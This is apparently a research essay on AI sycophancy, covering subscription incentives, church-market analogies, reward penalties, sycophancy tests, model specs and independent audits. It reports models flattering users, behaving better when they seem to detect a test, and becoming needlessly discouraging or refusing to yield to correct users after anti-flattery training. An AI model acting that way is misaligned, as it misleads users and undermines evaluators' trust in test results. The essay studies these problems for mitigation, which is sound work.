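The models in these experiments all argued for a seller, a candidate or a prosecutor. A company that sells subscriptions to an assistant needs its users to stay, and they may notice over time that the assistant's claims were false. So the experiments are stronger evidence that training for approval erodes honesty than of how fast this happens in a product people use every day.

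### Who pays for assistants

A company focuses most on the reactions that affect its income. OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and needed subscription income to keep growing to satisfy investors. A subscriber pays the same however much he uses the assistant, so the company mainly needs him to stay subscribed. Advertising would give it a stronger reason to prolong his conversations. OpenAI paused its work on advertising during the code red of December 2025 so that staff could improve ChatGPT.

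Business customers create a different pressure because they can check much of what they buy. Before signing a contract, a software company can test several assistants on problems it has already solved. Calcalist describes Anthropic as a leader in making money from AI because of its narrower focus, and reports that an OpenAI executive called Anthropic's progress a wake-up call about developers and business customers. Growth in sales to businesses should reward accuracy. But AI companies that sell to businesses also sell to the public, and an assistant that gives accurate answers about code may still flatter users who ask about their marriages.

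Companion products, which people use as friends or partners, give users little to check for accuracy, because users are paying for affection itself. Replika, one of the best known, ran on OpenAI's technology in 2020. When it began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety.

Assistants have also begun to attract politically different audiences. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among four assistants. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people could choose between a left-leaning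 and a right-leaning fact-checking bot. The left-leaning bot was chosen by 89 percent of liberals, and the right-leaning one by 64 percent of conservatives.

These choices do not prove that people wanted comfort, because they may have expected a source on their own side to be more accurate. There may also be an unserved audience on the right. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated answers to political questions, and liberals approved of the ordinary answers of every assistant except Grok more than conservatives did.

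AI companies' models may drift apart politically without the companies planning it. Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of each of three open models on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90 percent Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90 percent Republican. The two copies then gave different answers to 12 to 41 percent of new political questions, depending on the model. When both copies of a smaller model learned from the general public instead, the figure fell from 32 to 4 percent. Few real audiences are as one-sided as those in the experiment, so it shows that this drift can happen but doesn't measure how far it has gone. The models diverged because each copy learned from its own audience, whereas Mullainathan and Shleifer's newspapers did so deliberately, to avoid competing on price.

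### One assistant, many positions

The location model assumes that a supplier has to choose one position, as a church or a newspaper does, but an AI assistant can take a different position with each user.

Suppose users differ in how frank they want an assistant to be, with preferences spread evenly from 0 (pure reassurance) to 1 (complete bluntness). An assistant that treats everyone alike will do best near the middle, where it is an average of 0.25 away from what each user wants. That position leaves room for a blunter rival at 0.8.

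An assistant that can adjust to each user can satisfy everyone, leaving no unserved group for a rival to attract. The threat of a stricter newcomer, which kept McBride's strictest church from softening, disappears. The lone church's reason for softening also disappears, because a personalised assistant can be gentle with lukewarm users and severe with the rest. The number of companies then no longer affects how frank an assistant is with a given user. Companies would still compete on price, ability and how well they know each customer.

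| User's wish | Frankness when the assistant treats everyone alike | Frankness when it adjusts to each user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The user at 0.1 used to hear some unwelcome truths because the assistant also had to satisfy other people. Now he hears almost none, though average frankness has not changed. Answers can therefore become more comforting for the people who most want comfort without changing the average. Conlon and Schwardmann could not have detected this drift in their comparison of 54 models because they sent every model the same opening messages.

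Assistants already adjust their political answers to the user's wording and stated politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about contentious issues in the United States, Britain and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in which side's preferred terms they used, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the wording reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for open models and 4.2 percent for closed ones. The models' answers also moved toward the user's politics when a short biography identified the user as liberal or conservative.

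The location model exaggerates how well a company can tailor its answers to different users. An assistant has to guess what each person wants and may guess wrong, though better memory should make its guesses more accurate. A company also has a single reputation among all its users, and any of them can publish an answer that makes it look foolish. Training for one group can affect the answers that others get.

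### Whether rivals keep each other honest

Personalisation can also help users. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which companies want to influence what users do, and each user picks the assistant that leads to the best decisions. Suppose a drug maker wants patients to get well but also to take more pills, while an insurer wants them to get well but take fewer. If the two biases are equally strong, they cancel out, leaving only the shared goal of patients' health. When the drug maker's assistant hides evidence against a pill, the insurer's assistant can win over a doctor by revealing it.

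Collina and colleagues prove that if the companies' biases about each user can cancel out in this way, competition serves every user about as well as an honest assistant with all the companies' knowledge would. This conclusion can fail if each assistant has to treat everybody alike. A company may then keep useful information from all its users because it dislikes what some of them would do with it. An earlier paper, *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), developed the argument for a single user.

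The proof assumes that users can tell which assistant helps them most and that they get no pleasure from a belief itself. Neither assumption holds for the man with the food truck. The companies competing for him also all gain if he enjoys the conversation, so they share a bias that no competitor offsets. Competition should therefore protect users better against an assistant that promotes its owner's pills than against one that praises users' plans.

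More competition can leave users worse off on average, even when they judge well. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) gives an example in which two platforms offer different models that suit different users. When a new model arrives that is strong for most people, both platforms switch to it. A minority loses the model that suited it, and average user welfare falls slightly, from 0.85 to 0.84. The platforms also become more alike, as Berger expected churches to.

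*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models a market in which users dislike errors and suppliers must make an effort to avoid them. Competition lowers the price, but only to the point where keeping customers is still profitable enough to justify that effort. Suppliers stay careful because they would lose this profit if their customers left, unlike Smith's dissenting ministers, who became dull once their incomes were secure. This incentive works only for errors that customers eventually discover.

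### Where the comparison with churches fails

Iannaccone's explanation of strict churches mostly does not apply to assistants, because a lazy ChatGPT user does not make the next person's answers worse. Ratings are a partial exception. A few people's ratings help train the assistant everybody uses, so careless ratings make it slightly worse for everyone else. A company can deal with this by ignoring unreliable ratings instead of imposing strict rules on users.

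Many of an assistant's claims are easier to check than a preacher's, which should limit flattery about code or recipes, though not about a marriage or a career. People can also use several assistants more easily than they can belong to several churches. The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*, generally preferred OpenAI's new model in July 2026 but planned to keep a rival for certain kinds of debugging. Someone who puts the same question to two assistants can compare their answers, much as a reader of two slanted newspapers can work out roughly what happened. But people who want reassurance have little reason to ask twice. In the experiment that Törnberg and colleagues draw on, 71 percent of participants returned to an assistant they had already preferred. A second assistant that knows the user well may also offer the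 same comfort.

Finally, a leading AI model takes enormous amounts of money and computing power to build, whereas a new church needs only a room and a preacher. In McBride's terms, a new AI company needs a large share of the market to survive, so few enter. The AI market is therefore closer to the two or three great sects that Smith feared than to the thousand small ones he hoped would moderate one another.

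But many smaller companies build products on other companies' models, as Replika did, and the maker of a model can set rules for all of them. In 2021, after a debate about Replika, OpenAI banned adult content in products that used its technology, and the two companies parted ways. This resembles Eswaran's single church with several religious orders, which offers variety under one standard. As in his model, the result depends on what the leadership wants. OpenAI later decided to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT itself.

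### Religious chatbots

A church could run a chatbot that answers its members' questions about faith, or a company could sell one to believers of every denomination. They have different reasons to please people. A church has a creed to protect and gets its income from people who also come to services. A company that depends on subscriptions from Baptists, Catholics and people who are just curious would risk losing some of them each time its chatbot took a firm position, unless the chatbot told each group what that group already believed.

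A man might ask such a chatbot whether God will punish him for cheating his business partner. If both men attended the same church, a preacher who softened the answer would have to do so in front of the partner. The chatbot can reassure the man in private and later tell the partner that cheats will face judgment. It can thus go further than Swaggart, who reserved hell for people outside his congregation, by telling each user that hell is for everyone else. Neither man can check in this life what he is told, and believing it may do him no harm, so all the conditions for a strong drift toward comfort are present.

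A believer who wants severity can also get it from a chatbot, but it may not do him the same good. A churchgoer who valued frightening sermons because they kept him sober could not ask the preacher to relent whenever he wanted a drink. A chatbot that adjusts to its user may relent as soon as he asks, and he has no fellow members to notice that he is drinking. Without a congregation or fixed rules, severe words may therefore do little to restrain him, even if he wants them to.

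Researchers could test these predictions by asking religious chatbots the same moral and doctrinal questions while posing as users who differ in denomination, strictness and whether they are the guilty party or the victim. They could then compare the answers with the written teaching of each user's church. If church-run chatbots stayed close to that teaching while commercial ones changed their answers to suit the user, the source of income would be a likely cause. If both kinds softened their answers for the guilty party, the more likely cause would be the underlying general models, which had learned to agree with people before they were adapted for religious use.

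## Reducing flattery in training and testing

General-purpose models learn to agree with people before anyone adapts them to a particular product, so the most direct remedies change how developers train them. Others apply to the finished model or to the decision whether to release it.

### Correcting the reward

In the earlier worked example, raters who preferred the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time produced an assistant that agreed 88 percent of the time. A developer can counter this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for every agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more agreeable. In the example, it is 0.2, equal to the reward gap that the raters' preference created.

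The penalty also falls on agreement that the user deserves. Suppose the raters know nothing about catering and choose the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time whether or not the food-truck budget is sound. If the assistant starts out agreeing half the time and β is 0.1, training has these results:

| Change to the reward | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
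| None | 88% | 88% |
| 0.2 subtracted from agreeing answers | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 added to correct answers | 5% | Over 99% |

The penalty does less damage when raters know the subject. If raters chose the agreeing answer 80 percent of the time when the user was right, the assistant would still agree with a correct user more than 99 percent of the time after the same penalty. Developers therefore have good reason to hire raters with relevant expertise and let them look things up, which the raters in Sharma and colleagues' data could not do.

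Rewarding correct answers works much better in the table, but only because somebody knows which answers are correct. Developers can check arithmetic, code and many factual questions automatically. Nobody has an answer key for questions like the food truck one, where the theories of motivated belief predict the strongest drift. A model rewarded for correct answers might learn to correct people in general or only to correct their arithmetic.

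OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter less by scoring its replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal, according to the model's system card, the safety report published at its release in August 2025. On a fixed set of test messages, the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69 percent rarer among free users and 75 percent rarer among paying ones. The two models differed in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for the whole difference. Some users also found GPT-5 cold.

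### Examples in which the user is wrong

Developers can also write training examples in which the user's opinion is unrelated to the right answer. Google researchers tried this in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023). They took claims from public language tasks, added the opinions of invented users, and trained models to judge each claim the same way regardless of the user's opinion. A short round of this training made the models less likely to follow users' opinions on new prompts.

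The training examples need to include cases where the user is right, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by contradicting everybody. Blank and colleagues' experiment with swapped labels may have come close to this problem. The model almost never gave way under pushback afterwards, so it may have held on to its mistakes too. The swap also rewarded a small model's answers over a larger one's, which is poorly suited to training an assistant that has to do other tasks well.

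A related method penalises a model when its answer changes with the user's stated opinion. Imagine two requests with the same budget attached. In one, the man says he is confident of selling 200 meals a day and asks whether the budget is sound. In the other, he says he doubts the figure and asks the same question. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the assistant calls the budget sound in each case, the developer can subtract from the reward

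λ(p₁ − p₂)²

where λ sets the size of the penalty. If the assistant calls the budget sound 90 percent of the time for the confident man and 30 percent of the time for the doubtful one, the penalty is 0.36λ. It falls to zero if both figures become 10 percent. It also falls to zero if both become 90 percent, in which case the assistant praises a bad budget to everyone. The penalty makes answers consistent, so the developer still needs some other reward to make them accurate.

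The two requests must also contain the same evidence. If the confident man mentions that he sold 200 meals a day from the same spot last summer, the assistant should change its answer, and penalizing the change would teach it to ignore evidence. People's opinions are often evidence too, and a model has to learn how much weight each one deserves. The title of *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points to this difficulty.

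### Instructions and internal adjustments

A company can change a finished model's behaviour within minutes by editing its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* gives the wording of two such instructions. The milder one asks the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing and to point out problems gently. The firmer one tells it to treat the user's claims as "hypotheses to evaluate" and not to change an answer just because the user pushes back.

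Instructions against sycophancy can make a model more frank, but they can also make it vaguer and so less helpful. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three Chinese models on factual questions accompanied by a user's mistaken belief. Such an instruction reduced the rate at which that belief turned correct answers into incorrect ones by up to 6.5 percentage points. But when the models answered without reasoning first, the instruction also moved many answers from correct to uncertain, at rates of 21.8 percent for DeepSeek and 20.9 percent for Doubao. This shift was less common when the models reasoned first.

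Rephrasing users' statements as questions may be an easier remedy. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models agree more with users who seem more committed to their position. Turning users' statements into questions lowered sycophancy, and a two-step version lowered it most. The institute suggests that developers ask the model to do this in the system prompt. For example, the model would rephrase "I'm going to sell 200 meals a day" as "Will this truck sell 200 meals a day?" Users can also rephrase their own statements, though those who most want reassurance are unlikely to do so.

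A correction in the middle of a long conversation may not last. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, simulated users with delusional beliefs and interrupted the conversations in several ways, such as telling the model to be honest. The model explicitly pushed back after each interruption, but within a few turns it was affirming the delusion again. It criticised the same claims correctly when shown them outside the conversation. Luthra suspects that the model was following the pattern of its own earlier replies, but did not test this. Most of the interventions were run on one model, Claude Haiku 5.5. If this explanation is right, a company could have a second copy of the model judge important claims without seeing the conversation. That would require extra computing, and the second copy could miss details that made a strange claim true.

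Researchers have also tried to change the internal activity that accompanies flattery. As a model processes text, it computes numbers called activations, and some patterns in them are more common when it flatters. Researchers can weaken such a pattern while the model is writing, or retrain the parts of the model that produce it. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) used the second approach on two small Google models. One version of the method did better on several sycophancy tests with the 9-billion-parameter model but worse with the 2-billion-parameter one. In *Beacon*, Pandey, Chopra and colleagues (2025) also proposed adjusting activations, and found that the components of sycophancy they measured grew with a model's capability. A method that works on a small model may therefore need to be tested again on each larger one.

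### What the tests measure

Sycophancy tests measure different things. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers use the word for agreeing with false claims, excessive praise and withholding criticism, which makes results hard to compare.

| Test | What happens | What counts as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Beacon | The model chooses between two answers to a single message | Choosing the submissive answer over the better-reasoned one |
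| Syco-Bench | The model takes several short tests | Deferring to the user, mirroring his views or accepting delusional statements |
| Spiral-Bench | A suggestible simulated user talks to the model for 20 turns | Encouraging a delusional spiral |

An assistant can do well on a test of factual agreement and still encourage a disastrous decision. Suppose a man who wants to open a food truck says that most trucks sell 200 meals a day, and the assistant correctly tells him that this is wrong. He then says that he will resign on Friday and put his savings into the truck anyway. The assistant replies that it takes courage to follow a dream and gives him an accurate list of the permits he needs. A test that only checks facts would pass both replies, because neither contains a false statement. To catch this kind of flattery, a test has to include decisions and score the assistant on what it leaves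 out.

Tests also need enough pressure. The differences between Naveed and Fain's four assistants appeared only once a simulated user argued with them.

Some tests of responses to delusions try to separate sympathy from agreement. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) scores each reply from 1 (challenges the delusion) to 3 (validates it), and scores empathy separately. Under the grading rules in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a reply can say "you sound scared" without counting as validation. The grading also covers whether the reply diagnoses the user or calls his beliefs delusional. To do well on these tests, an assistant has to show sympathy without confirming the delusion.

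Nearly all of this work uses invented users. *DelusionEval* (2026) reviews the earlier tests of delusional conversations and finds that none used real conversations between people and chatbots.

### What Anthropic reports

Developers now run some of these tests before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an automated audit with about 4,100 sessions. In each session, one AI model probes the model under test by simulating a scenario from a largely handwritten list. Another model then scores the result on several dozen measures, including sycophancy, which the company defines as unprompted "excessive praise, agreement, or contrition", and, separately, encouragement of delusions.

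Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than Anthropic's earlier models, but it did worse than most recent Claude models on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. For example, when a system prompt told it to argue that the moon landing was faked, it more often went along, reasoning that the claim was false but did little harm. A lower sycophancy score therefore means that a model flatters less when it hasn't been told to, which does not guarantee that it is more honest.

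Anthropic also found signs that a model's good behaviour in tests may depend partly on recognising that it is being tested. In one scenario, a simulated user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model handled this well, declining to make major decisions for the user and directing him to a therapist and the people in his life. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but a tool that translates the model's activations into text suggested that the model was treating it as a graded exercise. The activations came from an early version of the model, and such translations can be wrong. If this one was right, the test shows how the model treats a dependent user when it expects to be graded, and it may treat a real user differently.

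Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best overall audit scores of any model to date. An overall score also covers risks such as fraud and weapons, so a model could improve on it without flattering less.

One developer's audits also provide little information about its rivals' models. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a comparison by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London. Grok and Gemini encouraged the simulated user's delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model tested did not. The companies have since replaced those models, so the ranking may have changed.

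### Too little agreement

Training against flattery can make an assistant unpleasant. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Mythos 5.1 also did worse than Mythos 5 on this measure and on warmth. These comparisons do not prove that reducing flattery made the models less pleasant, since each new model differs from the last in many ways.

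Some users have noticed AI models disagreeing needlessly. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains from personal impression that models from OpenAI and Anthropic keep qualifying claims that are simply true, and wonders whether the habit comes from efforts to avoid sycophancy.

It is less clear that people punish an assistant for talking down to them. In *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model*, the blogger micjm (2026) had an AI model judge which of two replies was more condescending in about 3,000 contests between assistants. Among 12 models, the more condescending ones tended to rank higher with voters (correlation 0.57). With so few models, this could be chance. Better models may also correct people more often, which the AI judge could mistake for condescension.

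The most serious overcorrection is refusing to yield to a user who is right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing sycophancy can damage a model's ability to change its answer for good reasons. Many tests would miss this, and some would give it a better score. A study of older models, summarised by the United Nations University, classed 58 percent of responses as sycophantic, although in three quarters of those the model had moved toward the right answer.

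*Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends reporting two rates together. The cave rate is the share of right answers that a model abandons when a user objects, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The correction rate minus the cave rate is a simple measure of whether the model can tell good objections from bad ones. In an invented example, three assistants each start with 80 right answers out of 100, and a user objects to all 100.

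| Assistant | Cave rate | Correction rate | Difference | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way easily | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 44 |
| Hardly ever gives way | 2% | 2% | 0 points | 79 |
| Weighs the objection | 5% | 60% | 55 points | 88 |

A test that measured only how often an assistant gives in when the user is wrong would give the best score to an assistant that never changes its answer. A better measure subtracts that rate from how often the assistant changes its answer when the user is right. An assistant that never changes its answer and one that always does then both score zero, because neither responds differently depending on whether the user is right.

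Whether objections help overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, c its cave rate and r its correction rate, objections raise accuracy only when

(1 − a)r > ac

At 80 percent accuracy, the correction rate has to be more than four times the cave rate, but at 50 percent it only has to be higher than the cave rate.

*Room to Reconsider* also found that when replies were too short for models to finish reasoning, caving and self-correction behaved like a single tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one suppressed the other. When models could write more, the two became separate tendencies, and self-correction became the larger effect. Some apparent sycophancy may therefore come from tests that force models to answer too briefly.

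The food truck question has no agreed right answer, so a tester would have to vary the user's reasons instead. The man could respond to the assistant's criticism by repeating that he feels confident in one version of the test, and by producing last summer's sales records in another. A good assistant would change its assessment much more often in response to the records.

### Keeping the remedy

A company that has reduced flattery can lose the improvement without meaning to. In the earlier example, a company released whichever of five candidates brought users back most often, and ten updates added about seven percentage points of flattery. If a new training method had first removed seven points, those ten updates would have added them back, even if the company kept using the method.

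The company may also drop the remedy on purpose. People were less satisfied with an accuracy-first assistant than with an ordinary one, and if satisfaction falls after an update, a manager can delete a line from the system prompt the same day. Changes to the training data last longer, but only until the company trains its next model. The company could instead refuse to release any candidate model that flatters more than the current one, but it would then have to reject some of the candidates its users liked best.

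## Changing incentives: revenue, governance, audits and law

A company that rejects the candidate model its users like best gives up income, so it needs a reason to do so. Outsiders or the company's founders could provide one by making its income depend less on approval, holding it to a written standard, showing users what they cannot judge for themselves, or making harmful flattery expensive. Churches and similar trades have tried several of these remedies, but their experience is only an analogy for AI.

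### Who pays, and for what

Hume wanted fixed salaries so that preachers would gain nothing by pleasing their hearers. Research cited in *Exporting Christianity* (Hanson and Xiang, 2013) found that American pastors' salaries rise faster with attendance where the congregation controls the church than where a higher body does. Those figures do not show whether pastors with steadier salaries preach harder truths.

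Smith's history suggests two ways a fixed income can fail. A frank assistant funded by a public grant could lose its users to a flattering rival, as his dissenting ministers lost the crowds to the Methodists, and could then no longer correct them. It may also flatter its funders instead of its users, as some clergy courted the gentry for promotion. A supplier can also want a large audience for its own sake, like the protected church in McBride's model. The managers of a publicly funded assistant might chase users to justify their budget.

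The leading AI companies depend on paying customers and investors. A subscription gives a company less reason than advertising does to prolong conversations, but the company still gains by keeping the subscriber. If a share c of subscribers cancels each month, the average subscriber stays for 1/c months, so at a monthly price P he brings in

P/c

In a hypothetical example, a subscription costs $20 a month and 5 percent of subscribers cancel each month, so the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400. If a more flattering model reduced cancellations to 4 percent, the average subscriber would stay for 25 months and pay $500, even if people spent no more time talking to the assistant each month. If flattery annoyed people and cancellations rose to 6 percent, the figure would fall to $333. Subscriptions therefore reward companies for whatever keeps people from leaving, which the experiments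 on users suggest is roughly today's level of flattery.

Business contracts do more to separate approval from income, since the person who pays is often not the person who talks to the assistant. An employer can check, for example, whether the code runs. But if the employer decides whether to renew by asking staff which assistant they enjoy, income depends on the staff's approval again. An assistant might also learn to please the managers who sign the contract, as Smith's clergy pleased their patrons. And business contracts don't help the man with the food truck, who is asking at home about his own money.

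*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Five months earlier, a memo had set its staff the goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent. The commitment and the goal can be consistent, because people may return to a product that does them good, but OpenAI itself decides which time on the site counts as beneficial.

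### Creeds and bishops

Churches have also tried to keep preaching consistent by writing doctrine down and giving someone authority over the preacher. Hanson and Xiang studied 130 American Protestant denominations with members abroad. About 55 percent are decentralised, meaning each congregation hires and fires its pastor and controls its own doctrine. In the centralised ones, a body above the congregation, such as a council of bishops, assigns and disciplines pastors and sets doctrine. A Baptist congregation can fire a pastor for insisting on a teaching that offends its members, whereas a Methodist pastor who drops an unpopular teaching may have to explain himself to a bishop.

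In Hanson and Xiang's model, a pastor who controls his own church works harder to attract members because he can set their contributions high enough to reward the effort. A headquarters that does none of the visiting sets them lower. Their data on membership abroad fit the model. Decentralised denominations did relatively better in countries with good communications and land transport, which make it easier for a pastor to keep in touch with members. Air transport, which should not affect visits to parishioners, made no such difference.

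Central control therefore seems to weaken a pastor's motive to please people, much as Hume's salary would, but it does not clearly protect severe doctrine. Hanson and Xiang counted a denomination as strict if it held at least half of nine beliefs and rules, including the damnation of non-believers and a strict moral code. Decentralised denominations were slightly less likely to be strict (correlation −0.16), but this could be chance. Two exceptions are the Methodists, whom an earlier draft (Hanson and Xiang, 2009) classes as centralised but who belong to the more liberal mainline, and the Assemblies of God, whom it classes as decentralised but who are Pentecostals, a generally strict group. The study also treats a denomination's doctrine as fixed, so it cannot show whether bishops slow a drift toward comfort.

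Preaching can change without a change in the official creed. At least 70 percent of these denominations officially hold that non-believers will suffer eternally, but in Pew's study, even evangelical preachers rarely used phrases such as "eternal hell". The two studies cover different sets of churches, but pastors can evidently leave out parts of their church's creed. An assistant could likewise obey a rule against false statements and still leave out the sales figure.

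### Whether a published rule binds

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Don't be sycophantic" among the rules in the early 2025 version. OpenAI still released a flattering update to GPT-4o that April, because nobody had attached a test to the rule.

OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance is now organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI wants the model to consider how a person might respond to consequences he has overlooked, but not to make the decision for him. Under that guidance, an assistant should tell the man that nothing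 supports his forecast of 200 meals a day and leave him free to buy the truck.

Another addition to the Spec could work against this. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec now explains how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people prefer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that information about a user already tends to make models agree too much. If a model's memory includes that a man dislikes criticism, the model might assume he prefers that it not mention his budget.

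Users can also ask for flattery. OpenAI's March 2026 account lists avoiding sycophancy as a default that people can override, not a hard rule. OpenAI says its defaults on truthfulness "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", so a user has to ask for a change explicitly. This protects users who merely sound hopeful, but not those who ask the assistant to be on their side.

A company can always change its rule instead of its model's behaviour. OpenAI says that when training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the model or the Spec. In October it moved its rule on controlling side effects from the strongest class of instructions to one that users can override. Because OpenAI published the change, Mowshowitz could notice it and object, which is the main advantage of a written rule over a private intention. Churches that revise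 a creed are open to the same scrutiny.

Reducing flattery has since brought OpenAI complaints about GPT-5 and protests when it retired GPT-4o. But few users still chose GPT-4o by the time OpenAI retired it, and the company had already let people choose a friendlier personality. These events don't show that OpenAI would keep the rule if it lost a tenth of its users as a result.

### Variety under one standard

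Eswaran's single church with several religious orders suggests how an AI company could please different users without lowering the standard for any of them. The company could offer a brisk personality and a gentle one, and require both to mention the sales figure.

A choice of personalities may not satisfy everyone. Tone made little difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, so a gentle voice might not keep a user who dislikes the disagreement itself. ChatGPT also has competitors, unlike the church whose religious orders Eswaran describes, so a user who dislikes all of its personalities can switch to Gemini. For the standard to hold, it would have to cover rival companies too, through an agreement or a law. Eswaran's own objection to religious monopoly would then apply, because nobody could escape a standard that turned out to be bad.

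### Boards that shareholders do not control

Anthropic has tried to protect its decisions from investors. When it filed to go public in October 2026, it described a structure in which a trust elects a majority of the board and the trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. This protects managers from shareholders who want faster growth but not from losing users, and the company still needs revenue to pay for computing.

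A board also rarely decides how an assistant should answer. OpenAI had a nonprofit board in charge when its managers released the flattering GPT-4o update. Anthropic's models have done well on some tests of sycophancy, but its governance is only one possible explanation, because the company also sells heavily to businesses and had developed a test for sycophancy by 2022. The comparison with bishops, whom congregations do not choose, adds little support, since Hanson and Xiang found no clear connection between central control and strictness.

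### Independent tests

A published sycophancy score would give users information they cannot get from their own conversations, where a compliment may seem deserved. Similarly, the Swiss study of operations suggests that better-informed patients avoided some unnecessary surgery. But those patients were physicians or had one in the family, which is much more help than a published score.

Companies' tests of their own models are a start. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering everything in the company's Model Spec that applies to text. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. The results include no separate score for sycophancy, and most of the conversations are simple ones in which nobody pushes the model hard. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses and also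 received the highest score.

That matters because models may favour their own work. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an external audit of 16 models, used AI judges and found that two of them slightly preferred their own answers. For each rule a company had published, the researchers wrote 20 prompts to test whether the company's model followed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84 percent of the time. The paper gives both 74 and 79 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 64 percent, but on rules that Google's researchers had written for an older chatbot. The researchers chose prompts to produce some failures, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

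In one of the failures, GPT-4.1 broke OpenAI's rule of rational optimism by offering comforting but unrealistic guarantees to a person who wanted encouragement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave balanced encouragement instead. Outside auditors can catch this kind of failure without knowing how the company trained its model.

Rivals can also audit each other. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for sycophancy, among other behaviours, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). A rival has the skill to find flaws and a motive to report them, much as the insurer in Collina and colleagues' model reveals what the drug maker hides. But either company can decline to take part again.

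Public ridicule led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update, which is the best evidence that outside information changes an assistant. No test score was involved, but regular scores could help people detect a slow rise in flattery that would not be visible in any single screenshot.

Scores can fail in several ways. A company may train its model to do well on the published questions, or the model may behave better when it detects a test. Some customers could use the ranking to find the most flattering assistant. Auditors who send every model the same message from a new account will miss flattery that depends on what an assistant has stored about its user. To detect this flattery, researchers need access to real conversations, with the users' consent and their names removed. Companies have reason to refuse, both to protect privacy and to avoid embarrassment.

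### Ratings after the outcome is known

A company could also keep learning from users' approval but ask for it later. Suppose 200 people show an assistant food-truck budgets with unsupported sales forecasts. Half get a reassuring answer and lease a truck at once. The other half get a frank answer that advises them to rent a stall for a few weekends first. In each group, 70 people then sell too few meals to make a living and 30 sell enough. All 200 people rate their answer out of 5 on the day they receive it and again a month later.

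| Average rating | Reassuring answer | Frank answer |
|---|---|---|
| On the day | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| After a month, the 70 who sold too few meals | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| After a month, the 30 who sold enough | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| After a month, everyone | 2.8 | 4.2 |

The reassuring answer is rated 0.6 points higher than the frank one on the day, but 1.4 points lower a month later. A reward model trained on the first set of ratings would score reassurance higher, while one trained on the second would score frankness higher. People's tastes had not changed between the two ratings, but the 70 people in the first group had learned what they had lost by being reassured.

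Missing replies can reverse the result again. Suppose 65 of the 70 disappointed people in the reassured group have cancelled their subscriptions and don't answer the later survey, while everybody else does. The average for the reassuring answer rises to 4.23, just above the average for the frank one. A company that surveys only its remaining users would conclude that reassurance had served people well. It would do better to survey former subscribers too, and to ask how many meals they sold as well as how they feel about the advice.

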